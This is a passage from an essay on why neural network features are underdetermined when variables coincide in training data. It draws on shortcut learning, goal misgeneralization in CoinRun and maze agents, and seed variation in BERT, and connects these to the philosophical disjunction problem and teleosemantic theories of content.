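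Larger models have the same problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on the training distribution. One of its examples is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate *β* and the infectious period *D*. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so early data determine that difference but not *β* or *D* separately, much as the labels determine *w*_a + *w*_b but not *w*_a − *w*_b. Fits that started from different values of *D* matched the early cases equally well, but some of their forecasts of the peak were orders of magnitude apart.

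### The variable that is easier to learn

Real networks often have something like the factor of 3. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images of single objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten colours and ten surface textures, so that they could make any two of these variables coincide. In one training set, shape and colour coincided. Every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so either variable was enough to get the label right. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, then fitted probes for each variable to the activations in the upper layers.

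In both networks, the probes read colour much more accurately than shape. When shape coincided with texture instead, they read shape more accurately than texture. The proof in the previous section shows that a gap like this can appear only on pictures where the two variables don't coincide. In two layers of AlexNet, the probes read shape less accurately after training than before, although shape predicted every label perfectly.

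The same order already appeared in untrained networks with random weights, where colour was the easiest of the three variables to read, followed by shape and then texture. An untrained network has no information about the labels, so these differences must come from the network's design and from how each variable appears in the pixels.

Hermann and Lampinen also let one variable predict the label perfectly and varied how often a second one matched it. At match rates from 10% of pictures, which is chance with ten possible values, up to 80%, the second variable was generally no easier to read from the trained network than from an untrained one, and often harder. It became slightly easier only at 90%. So training can do little to make a variable easier to read, even when it predicts the label well, if another variable predicts the label better.

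A network can rely more on the easier variable even when that variable predicts the label less well. In a further test, the inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first half encoded a variable that a single layer can compute, and the second half encoded a parity rule (roughly, whether a count of ones is odd or even), which takes several layers. The parity rule agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easier variable once that variable's agreement reached 80%. The same kind of network could learn the parity rule, and used it when the easier variable was a poor predictor. There were only 256 training examples, and the result might change with more.

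The best-known cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a network controls an agent in a game and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always against a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

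In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues retrained the agent and tested it on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moves right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues, who were presenting their own remedy, think the trained agent's small advantage probably comes from avoiding obstacles better, not from heading for the coin. They also show the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

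The first test ruled out the coin but left at least two candidates, since moving right and reaching the wall also coincided in training. To tell these two apart, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Each new kind of conflict input rules out more candidates, but only ones that somebody has thought of.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead. Excluding trials where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour influenced the choice more than shape, as it did with the pictures of triangles and trapezoids. They report that their agents behaved consistently across seeds, which suggests that the preference comes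 from a bias in how such networks learn rather than from their random starting weights.

A small amount of variety in training can change what a network learns. When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had the coin in a random place, agents were much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with the coin placed uniformly at random in the last fifth of the level, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere. Agents in mazes needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in the top right corner, and the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. So there is no general rule for how much two variables must differ in training before a network stops using one as a proxy for the other.

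These experiments show how networks are disposed to respond. If a feature in the CoinRun network fires near the right-hand end of the level, with or without a coin there, it may be correctly representing the end of the level or incorrectly representing a coin. A feature that fires on an empty meadow is ambiguous in the same way. The bias towards easily learned variables explains how the CoinRun feature came to respond this way, but whether it also determines which reading is right is a separate question.

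### Same data, different seeds

Sometimes no variable has enough of an advantage to be learned every time, and what the network learns varies with the random seed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started with the same BERT weights and used the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

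Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. McCoy and colleagues then gave the copies a diagnostic test with conflict inputs. In ordinary data of this kind, if the first sentence contains all the words of the second, it usually implies the second. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where the second sentence rearranges words from the first but isn't implied by it, the copies scored between 5% and 55%. On pairs where the only change was a swap of subject and object, they scored between 0% and 66%.

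Most copies relied on shared words, and the seed affected how heavily, so the copies don't divide into some that learned grammar and others that learned to compare words. The average copy scored 28% on the rearranged sentences, where guessing would score 50%. On some sentences, the seed made hardly any difference. For example, no copy scored above 4% when the first sentence was passive, as in "the student was stopped by the doctor", and the second was "the student stopped the doctor". The two variables also didn't coincide perfectly, since even the standard test has a few pairs in which the sentences use nearly the same words but the first doesn't imply the second.

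McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that is closer to the two-weight example. The experimenters trained 100 copies of each of six kinds of network on artificial data that fitted two grammatical rules. For some kinds, every copy learned the same rule. For others, some copies strongly followed one rule and some strongly followed the other. So whether the seed matters depends on the network's design as well as on the data.

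The 100 BERTs seem to have learned two kinds of solution, with some variation within each, although their scores are spread over a range. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites work by Juneja and colleagues, who divided the same 100 copies by how well they did on the rearranged sentences. The weights of the better and worse copies lie in separate "basins", which are regions of low loss with a ridge of higher loss between them.

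In the BERT experiment, all the copies shared one *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of general text. D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained five BERTs from different seeds, made 20 copies of each, and trained each copy further. Scores on the standard test stayed within about one percentage point, but scores on the diagnostic tests varied both between the five BERTs and among the 20 copies of each.

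They found the same pattern in images. Fifty copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies therefore differ in some way that ordinary photographs don't reveal. This test doesn't show which variables each copy relies on, because pixelation doesn't put two specific variables in conflict.

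BERT is much smaller than current language models, and newer work suggests that size reduces some of the differences between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained language models of several sizes from different seeds and compared their next-word probabilities. Early in training, the models quickly became more alike, then quickly grew apart. Slow convergence followed, which was faster in larger models and absent in the smaller ones. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. The study doesn't settle whether larger models learn the same thing when variables coincide, because it measured average agreement over text. The 100 BERTs also agreed closely until they were tested on sentences made to separate the variables.

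*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines accidental correlations in the data used in the final stages of training a language model. It compares versions of Tülu 3, an openly available model, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all trained on the same examples in those stages. The models had learned to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian, and to leave out an opening line such as "Sure, here is the code" when a request contained the words "Write a Python function". Adding such a trigger to a prompt shifted the answers at all three sizes. The smallest model showed the effect most consistently, with no clear trend otherwise. The paper compares model sizes, not random seeds, and it measures the models' answers without examining their internal features. Still, it shows that a model about a thousand times the size of the larger BERT can learn an accidental correlation from its data.

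When two copies trained on the same examples respond differently, each still has definite dispositions, so variation between seeds is not itself a sign of indeterminacy. But anyone with a theory of content must choose between two views, both of which fit the experiments. If dispositions determine content, corresponding features in the two copies may represent different things, even though no training example separated those things. If the examples and labels determine content, both features represent the same thing, and one of them misrepresents it more often.

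### Features that track a mixture

A network can also rely on both variables to some degree. D'Amour and colleagues had the BERT copies rate how similar sentences such as "a doctor is walking" were to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The difference between the two scores shows how strongly a copy links the profession to women. They then correlated these differences with the actual share of women in each profession in the United States. Across copies that did about equally well at the task, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so a copy's accuracy on the ordinary test was a poor guide to how much it relied on gender.

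Suppose a feature's activation is 1.4 × cow + 0.6 × grass, where each variable is either 1 or 0. A cow on grass gives 2.0, a cow on a beach 1.4, an empty meadow 0.6 and a street 0. If a researcher counts the feature as firing when its activation is above 1, it fires on cows. With a threshold of 0.5 it fires on cows or grass, and with a threshold of 1.5 it fires only on both together. These are three of the four readings from the cow and grass table, and all three fit the training pictures, which give only 2.0 or 0. The feature may not have a threshold of its own, because later layers can use the activation directly.

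Some theory suggests that mixtures are normal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, analysed networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero unless the weighted sum of their inputs is positive. In their model of the data, some variables always go with the label, while background variables are independent of the label. They proved that training can still build the background variables into the network.

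Networks can learn features that are irrelevant to the task because their neurons come to respond mainly to one class. For example, a neuron might be active mostly on cows, in a collection where every photograph is fairly bright, whatever it shows. A neuron learns only from the inputs on which it is active. Cow pictures increase its weights on whatever they contain, including brightness. Pictures without cows would reduce the weight on brightness, but the neuron is inactive on most of them. It therefore learns to respond to brightness, even though brightness doesn't help identify cows. If later photographs are dark, the neuron's activation drops even when there is a cow. Zhang and colleagues showed that a purely linear network doesn't do this, because the two effects cancel. The proof depends on simplified data and a small network, although they also report supporting evidence from deeper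 ones.

If a feature can include variables that don't predict the label at all, it would not be surprising for a feature to include two that each predict it perfectly. No conflict input can show which of the two a mixed feature "really" tracks. If the feature responds somewhat more to cow than to grass, it may represent cows inaccurately or represent some combination such as "cow or grass".

### Both variables inside one network

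When a network's output follows one variable, the network may still contain information about the other. In Hermann and Lampinen's networks, probes could often still partly decode the variable that the output didn't follow. For example, training on pictures where colour gave the answer made probes for shape less accurate, but in many cases they still did better than chance. As Barez and colleagues warned about probes in general, this doesn't show that the network uses the information.

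Different parts of one system can follow different variables. The CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. Both learned from the same levels, in which the coin, the end wall and rightward movement all went together. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference, but the estimates were much higher at the end of the level. In levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the actor kept moving right past it. The critic had learned to follow the wall and the actor had learned to move right, and neither followed the coin.

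Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of the maze networks that Langosco's team had trained. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere and kept 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them and, with the same weights, went to the corner in others. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time from three distances in the maze, including how far the cheese was from where the paths split.

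The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 *channels*, each a grid of 16 by 16 activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the strongest activations in 11 of these channels moved with it. To check whether the agent's moves depended on these 11 channels, they copied the channels' activations from one maze into another, as in the interchange interventions described earlier. When the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, the copy changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the copy changed the move in 11%. That 11% should have been close to zero if the channels affected the agent only through the position of the cheese, so they also carry a little other information.

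Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent towards a chosen spot with no cheese in it. Moving the cheese there worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. Mini and colleagues also found that adding a certain pattern of activations made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go there.

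In the maze, the positions of the cheese and the top-right corner coincided only imperfectly. The cheese could be on any free square in the block, so an agent that just went to the corner would often have missed it in training. Heading for the top right from a distance and then finding the exact square was useful, which may be why the network tracked both the corner and the cheese. If the cheese had always been on the corner square, training would have given the network no such reason to track the cheese separately.

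When a network has separate parts for two variables, we can't infer what each part represents just from which variable the agent follows. If an agent in a maze turns towards an empty corner instead of the cheese, the channels that track the cheese may still mark its location correctly, so the wrong turn isn't evidence that they misrepresent anything.

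## What is the disjunction problem, and is this the same problem?

A channel that tracks cheese can misrepresent something only if it still represents cheese when it fires and no cheese is present. Philosophers have tried for decades to explain how a physical state can represent one thing when something else caused it. The best-known form of this difficulty is the *disjunction problem*. It resembles the puzzle about cow and grass, but the name covers several problems, and only one of them closely matches that puzzle.

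### How error disappears

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) describes a version called the crude causal theory, in which a state represents horses if and only if a horse causes every occurrence of it. Suppose horses usually cause a certain state in someone's brain, and one night a cow outside her window causes it too. We want to say that she has mistaken the cow for a horse. But under this theory the state can't represent horses, because a cow has now caused it. At best it represents "horse or cow at night", so the state is correct when the cow causes it that night.

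Any other mistake would disappear in the same way, because each new cause is added to the list of things the state represents. Logicians call a claim joined by "or" a disjunction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor made the difficulty widely known as the disjunction problem in 1984.

Replacing causes with correlations doesn't help. Suppose that out of 1,000 occasions, 100 involve a horse and another 20 involve a cow that looks like a horse in the dark, and the state occurs on exactly those 120. When it occurs, the chance of a horse is 100/120, or about 83%, but the chance of a horse or a horse-like cow is 100%. If we pick the variable with the closest correlation, we will always get one that includes the cases we wanted to count as errors.

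Philosophers usually treat this as a decisive objection. A belief that today is sunny has to be false on days that aren't sunny, or it wouldn't be that belief. Errors don't have to be rare, either. Cummins, in *Covariance II*, discusses someone who systematically mistakes shrews for mice. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, goes further and argues that there may be no colours at all, in which case our experiences of colour are wrong in the same way every time. Several leading theories have trouble allowing for this kind of error, which she considers a serious objection to them. A feature that represented cows but fired on every empty meadow would be a milder example of it.

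A thought can be caused by something it isn't about without being a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" may make someone think of dogs without believing anything false. We still need to explain why that thought is about dogs and not about the question. A language model's horse feature might likewise fire on a sentence about saddles without this being an error.

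One way to allow for error is to say that the state represents only what causes it under good conditions, such as daylight and a short distance. This excludes cows mistaken for horses at night. Fodor objected that the state might just as well represent "horse in good light", and that even if it represents horses by day, something has to explain why it represents the same thing at night. The approach also doesn't help separate cow from grass, because even the sharpest training photograph of a cow also shows grass.

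### Dretske's account and its dilemma

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that learning fixes the content. His theory starts from *indication*. A state *N* indicates a condition *F* if *F* always holds when *N* occurs, given suitable background conditions:

P(*F* | *N*) = 1.

A state can't indicate something that isn't so. Dretske therefore distinguished what a state indicates from what it represents. During learning, a state comes to control behaviour because it indicates *F*, which gives it the function of indicating *F*. It then represents *F* even if it later occurs without *F*, much as a heart still has the function of pumping blood when it fails to.

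Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that Dretske faces a dilemma over whether the correlation must be perfect. If it must, the content is definite, because the state represents whatever it was perfectly correlated with during learning. But then the state can never have been wrong in that period, and real learners make many mistakes. Learning also has to stop at some point for later errors to count as errors, but people refine their skills for decades. Fodor added that a fox that sets off a learner's "dog" state the day after training ends would also have set it off the day before, so we could equally say that she had learned to recognise the category "dog or fox".

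If the correlation can be imperfect, a state can be wrong even during learning, but it will then correlate with many things at once. In Buckner's example, a state that controls how a bird eats indicates "housefly", "fly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck" to different degrees. Learning from rewards is sensitive only to how well each of these correlates with the reward, so they all have some claim to be the state's content. Buckner draws on the work of Godfrey-Smith, who had already concluded in *Indication and adaptation* (1992) that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails to produce representation.

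Artificial networks avoid one of these difficulties because training usually has a definite last update, after which the weights stay fixed. But if variables coincide, even the strict version of the account doesn't determine what the feature represents. In the simplified cow classifier, P(cow | fires) and P(grass | fires) are both 1 throughout training, so the feature indicates both cows and grass.

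Dretske had a rule for choosing which of the several things a state indicates is its content. In Cummins' summary, the content is the information that is "nested in no other informational content" of the state. For example, "animal" is nested in "horse", because anything that is a horse is an animal. A state that indicates both therefore represents "horse". But in the cow photographs, the presence of either variable guarantees the other, so each is nested in the other and the rule excludes both.

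A defender of the strict version could insist that a law of nature must connect the state to its content, that a regularity in the photographs is not enough, and that no law puts grass under cows. But whether a law connects the feature to cows depends on how the feature would respond to cows that aren't on grass, which we can't learn from the training photographs.

### Mistaken causes, causal chains and shared surroundings

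Fodor's term has come to cover at least three difficulties, which differ in how the candidates for the content are related.

| Difficulty | Candidates for the content | How they are related |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken causes | horse; horse or cow at night | the wider candidate adds the errors to the narrower one |
| Causal chain | cow; light from the cow; pixels | each causes the next |
| Shared surroundings | fly; food; small, dark, moving thing | they occur together in the frog's environment |

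A causal chain connects a cow to the feature that responds to it. Light bounces off the cow, a camera turns the light into pixels, and the early layers compute activations from the pixels. The feature could represent any of these. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober treat this *distality problem* as separate from the disjunction problem and say a theory has to solve both. Ruling out cows at night, for instance, still leaves several candidates along the chain, because a horse seen in daylight also reaches the brain through light on the retina.

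In the example of coinciding properties that philosophers discuss most, a frog feeds by shooting out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. Fodor assumed for the sake of argument that every fly in the frog's environment is a small, dark, moving thing, and vice versa. The state in the frog's visual system that triggers the tongue then correlates equally well with flies and with small, dark, moving things. A snap at a small, dark, moving thing that isn't a fly involves misrepresentation if the state represents flies, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things.

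The philosopher Ken Aizawa objects to the obvious reply that the state represents flies or food because that is what the frog needs. In the discussion below Gualtiero Piccinini's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post about attempts to explain content in physical terms, he argues that a frog can get its flies by representing moving black dots, since snapping at the dots often yields a fly. Frances Egan raises a harder case in the same discussion. Whatever natural relation connects a mental state to cows also connects it to "undetached cow parts", and wherever there is a cow, there are undetached cow parts. Photographs could separate cows from grass, but no photograph could separate cows from undetached cow parts.

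Dretske's own example was a type of bacterium that lives in water and can't tolerate oxygen. It contains tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* explains that the field lines slope, so a bacterium that swims along them heads down towards the mud, where there is little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacterium upwards to its death. In that case, the magnets have misrepresented where the oxygen-free sediment is if that is what they represent, but they made no error if they represent the direction of the local magnetic field.

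The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Dretske was mainly worried about distality, because the magnetic field is closer to the bacterium's detector than the sediment is. But the sediment doesn't cause the field, so this isn't a causal chain like the one from cow to pixels. The field and the sediment are correlated because of where the bacterium lives. According to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), such bacteria typically swim north in the northern hemisphere and south in the southern one, and both directions lead down. This makes the bacterium's case more like the frog's than Dretske's response suggests.

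He responded by requiring that the creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing, so that there is no fixed list of nearby signals the state could represent instead. Critics dispute whether this solves the distality problem, and it doesn't separate cow from grass. Suppose a classifier also receives sound and learns to use mooing. If cows still appear only on grass and grass only with cows, mooing is as good a sign of grass as of cows, and so is any other signal the classifier learns to use.

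### Which of these is the cow and grass problem?

Cows and grass coincide because they appear in the same scenes. Both are present whenever the feature fires during training, so none of those activations would be an error, whether the feature represents cows or grass. Cows and grass also don't form a causal chain, because neither one's appearance affects the feature by way of the other.

But the comparison with the frog is imperfect. The fly and the small, dark, moving thing are the same object, and the frog can detect that it is food only by how it looks. The philosopher Karen Neander argues that the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving, because its visual system isn't sensitive to nutritional value. Cow and grass are different objects, and a network could be sensitive to either or both. Neander's argument would settle what a feature represents only if the feature responded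 to just one of them.

The candidates in the frog's case also differ in what they do for the frog. Food keeps it alive, while darkness and movement matter only because they lead to food. *Teleosemantics*, the main reply to the disjunction problem, derives a state's content from its function, so it can use differences like this. Cows and grass don't differ in this way for the cow classifier, because its loss is the same for either label.

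The distinction between shared surroundings and mistaken causes is less sharp than the table suggests. If no cow ever appeared at night while someone was learning about horses, "horse" and "horse or cow at night" were true on exactly the same occasions, so they coincided just as cow and grass do. The two cases still differ in which candidates remain if we can justify ignoring awkward disjunctions, which resemble the invented colour word "grue" in Nelson Goodman's puzzle. Ignoring them leaves only "horse" in the first case, but both cow and grass in the second, and these are equally ordinary properties.

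If the feature later fires on an empty meadow, the problem of mistaken causes arises as well, because the response would be correct if the feature represented "cow or grass". But a theory that excluded the disjunction would still have to choose between "cow" and "grass".

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was to rank the causes. On his theory of *asymmetric dependence*, a state represents dogs if it meets three conditions:

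1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round.
3. The dependence holds now, regardless of how the connections arose.

Cummins illustrates this with mice and shrews. Mice set off a person's "mouse" state by looking mousey. Shrews set it off too, but only because they look like mice. If the person learned to tell the two apart, only mice would still set it off. If mousey looks no longer had any effect, neither animal would. So the shrew connection depends on the mouse connection, but not vice versa. The state therefore represents mice, and someone who is in it because of a shrew has made a mistake.

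Cummins objects that the result depends on where we break the connection. We could also break the mouse connection by supposing that a disease changes how mice look, and then shrews would still set off the state. To get the asymmetry, Fodor has to break the shrew connection at the animal's appearance and the mouse connection at the link from appearance to state. Cummins admits he has no decisive argument against this, but thinks that a theory that needs such careful choices no longer explains why the state represents mice.

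In another of his examples, a girl called Broomhilda belongs to a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has never seen one and wouldn't recognise one, so she learns to catch them by practising on shrews. Shrews come to set off a mental state in her. They wouldn't do so if the state had no connection to mice, because the tribe trains her only to get a mouse. But the state would have no connection to mice without its connection to shrews, because she has learned only from shrews. Each connection therefore depends on the other, but Cummins insists that the state represents mice. Fodor would reply that only present dependence counts, which Cummins finds ad hoc.

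A well-placed electrode could presumably trigger the "dog" state in someone's brain whether or not dogs could, which would violate the second condition. Researchers routinely intervene on artificial networks in this way. They can set an activation to any value, as they did in the maze network, and this would work even if the feature didn't respond to anything in the input.

The causal chain also raises a problem. If dogs trigger a state only through how they look, the dog connection depends on the connection from the look to the state, so the state should represent the look. Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* reports Fodor's reply that almost any glimpse or sound can make someone think of a cow, given suitable background beliefs. The list of such signals is endless, and Fodor held that a simple mental symbol can't represent an endless list. This reply is weaker for an image classifier, because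 a fixed grid of pixels, each with a limited number of values, allows only a finite, though astronomical, number of inputs.

It is also unclear why foxes should be able to set off a brain state only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that the state means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, but this assumes the meaning that the theory is supposed to explain. Boghossian also argues that Fodor's theory needs error-free situations, a weakness Fodor criticised in other theories. For a state's other causes to depend on *P*, there must be a possible situation close to ours in which only *P* can cause the state.

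We can set these objections aside and apply the theory to a feature that responds to cow and grass through separate connections. Let its activation again be 1.4 × cow + 0.6 × grass, and say it fires above 0.5, so either one is enough. If a researcher sets the cow weight to zero, an empty meadow still produces 0.6 and the feature fires. If she sets the grass weight to zero instead, a cow on a beach still produces 1.4. Neither connection depends on the other, so Fodor's second condition fails for both cow and grass. Grass differs in this way from a brown and white boulder that looks like a cow, which would set off the feature through the cow connection.

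Cummins says that a state with two connections on a par expresses a disjunction, so this feature would represent "cow or grass", and activating on an empty meadow would not be an error. An objection about jade makes even this answer doubtful. The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose that both activate a "jade" state and that nobody can tell them apart. Breaking the state's connection to either mineral then breaks its connection to the other, so it can't represent jadeite or nephrite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can't represent jade either, because breaking the connection to one of the minerals also breaks the connection to jade as a whole. By the same reasoning, breaking the cow connection would break the connection to "cow or grass", and the feature would have no content.

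The answer also changes with the threshold. With a threshold of 1, the theory favours cow, and with a threshold of 1.5, it favours the two together. If later layers use the activation without any threshold, nothing in the network determines which of these answers is correct.

### A horse vector and a cow at night

In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue posted on an online forum, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen apply the disjunction problem to interpretability. They say that philosophers looking for the content of a brain state and researchers looking for the content of an activation face basically the same problem. Both groups began by looking at causes and correlations.

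Petersen stresses that the error must not depend on an outside judge. When a classifier labels a raccoon as a cat, we call this a mistake because we want the classifier to pick out only cats. Similarly, a false statement in Wikipedia is false because of how its readers understand it. A theory of content has to explain how a state could be wrong by its own standard.

Wentworth's example is a network that removes noise from images and has a direction, or activation vector, for horses. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the network activates the horse vector and fills in the picture as if it showed a horse. A researcher looking for a vector that is active if and only if there is a horse would reject this one, or might classify it as *polysemantic*, the usual term for a neuron or direction that responds to several unrelated things. On Wentworth's description, the vector represents only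 horses, and the network sometimes activates it by mistake. A list of the inputs that activate a vector isn't enough to tell whether the vector is polysemantic or is sometimes activated by mistake.

Wentworth and Petersen suggest looking at both what activates the vector and what training optimised it for, although Wentworth doubts that this is necessarily the right approach. One commenter on the dialogue notes that the tool used to find a vector may pick out the wrong one. If a supposed cat direction also responds to raccoons, the network's real cat detector may be elsewhere and not respond to raccoons. The commenter adds that later layers may correct a detector's errors, so the network as a whole can still be right. Another commenter asks why the network should contain a horse detector at all, since enough components that each respond to something like "horse or night cow or submarine"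 could recognise horses perfectly if the network combined them well.

If the last suggestion is right, a wrong response doesn't establish that a direction represents one particular thing. Training may have pushed the network as a whole to recognise horses without pushing any single direction to fire only on them. Before calling a direction a mistaken horse detector, a researcher would need evidence that its role is to detect horses, beyond the fact that it responds as a horse detector would on most inputs.

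Another commenter proposes a test based on prediction. Calling the animal a horse is a mistake if it leads to a wrong prediction about what a flashlight will reveal. If the observer expects a 50% chance of brown fur and a 50% chance of black and white patches, "horse or cow at night" may be an accurate description of the state. The test is based on a state's effects rather than its causes, so it applies most easily to systems that make predictions they can check. It is harder to apply to the cow classifier, which outputs only a label, because that label is "cow" on both readings.

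Wentworth and Petersen's proposal works best when training has distinguished between the candidates for what a vector represents. If the network trained on pictures of cows at night, treating them as horses would have raised the loss, and the updates would have counteracted that response. That is a reason to say that the vector represents horses and that its remaining responses to night cows are errors. But if training included no cows at night, as one commenter supposes of our evolutionary past, nothing counteracted the response. The same is true of the cow classifier's feature, because no training photograph showed an empty meadow or a cow on a beach.

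## Can the training history settle what a feature represents?

Even if training never corrected the cow classifier's response to an empty meadow, other facts about the training, such as why people labeled the photographs as they did, might determine what the feature represents. Teleosemantics, which derives a state's content from its function, is the most developed attempt to use such facts.

### From selection to misrepresentation

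The theory borrows its idea of function from biology. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the usual definition, that a part's function is the effect that explains why selection favoured parts of that type in the recent past. Salivary glands secrete saliva and take up space in the head. Animals benefited from the saliva, so secreting it is the glands' function and taking up space isn't. A function also sets a standard. A blocked gland is malfunctioning because secreting saliva is still its function.

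The same reasoning applies to parts that produce signals. Dragonflies have neurons that fire only when a target of a certain size moves in a certain direction. The dragonfly then quickly moves to intercept the target, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. Suppose, as Artiga does at first, that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. Selection then seems to have favoured the neurons because they fired when a mosquito was near, so their firing represents a mosquito. If a drifting seed sets them off, they misrepresent, because they have failed to do what selection favoured them for. The seed isn't part of the content, because it doesn't help explain why dragonflies have the neurons.

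*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) says that the overwhelming majority of teleosemanticists base functions on history in this way. These functions are called etiological. The objection that worries these philosophers most is Swampman, an imaginary creature that forms by chance as an atom-for-atom copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. Swampman behaves as Davidson would, but he has no history, so on this view his brain states have no content. Similarly, if someone filled a network with random weights that happened to match those of the trained cow classifier, it would label photographs equally well, but its features would also represent nothing.

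Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training can play the role of natural selection, because it tends to keep the weights that reduce the loss, much as natural selection tends to keep the traits that increase fitness. They acknowledge that mutations are random whereas training moves the weights towards a lower loss. But they don't think this matters, since both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Training also usually adjusts a single network instead of choosing among competitors, though this is less of a problem for theories on which learning from feedback can create functions too.

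*Teleosemantics!*, a post on an online forum, puts the idea in terms of optimisation, saying that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. The post points out that mutual information is symmetric, so it can't explain why a map is about a territory and not the other way round. Optimisation can, because the mapmaker changes the map to fit the territory. By the same reasoning, the cow feature is about the photographs, not the reverse. But the feature came to fit cow and grass equally well.

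### What produces the feature and what uses it

Suppose annotators labelled photographs by whether they showed a cow, but the feature responds only to grass, and the later layers output "cow" whenever it fires. Teleosemanticists disagree about which part of this history determines what the feature represents.

On Karen Neander's view, as Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, a perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of being reliably produced by, so she takes the frog's state to represent something small, dark and moving. On this account our feature represents grass, because although cows and grass always appeared together in the training photographs, the pixels showing grass raised the activation each time and those showing the cow didn't. We can therefore use Neander's account to tell which of the coinciding variables a feature represents before any conflict input occurs.

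One drawback of this account is that the feature may represent something more superficial than either cow or grass. If any finely textured green area makes the feature fire, the feature probably represents such areas, and firing on artificial turf would be correct. The account also doesn't help decide what the feature represents when both cow and grass raise its activation.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on what uses the state. A sender produces a signal, and a receiver acts on it. The signal's content is whatever we have to mention in the shortest adequate explanation of how the receiver succeeded in the past. This explanation leaves out background conditions such as gravity. A dragonfly's motor system succeeded when there was a mosquito to catch, so the signal it acts on represents a mosquito.

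In the classifier, the layers up to the feature are the sender and the later layers are the receiver. The receiver succeeded when it answered "cow" and the annotators had written "cow", which they did because they saw one. Artiga explains that on this kind of theory we take the signal as given and ask what else had to be true for the receiver to succeed. We therefore exclude causes that matter only because they produce the signal, such as the light on a dragonfly's retina or, in our example, the grass that made the feature fire. So the feature represents "cow" on Millikan's account and "grass" on Neander's.

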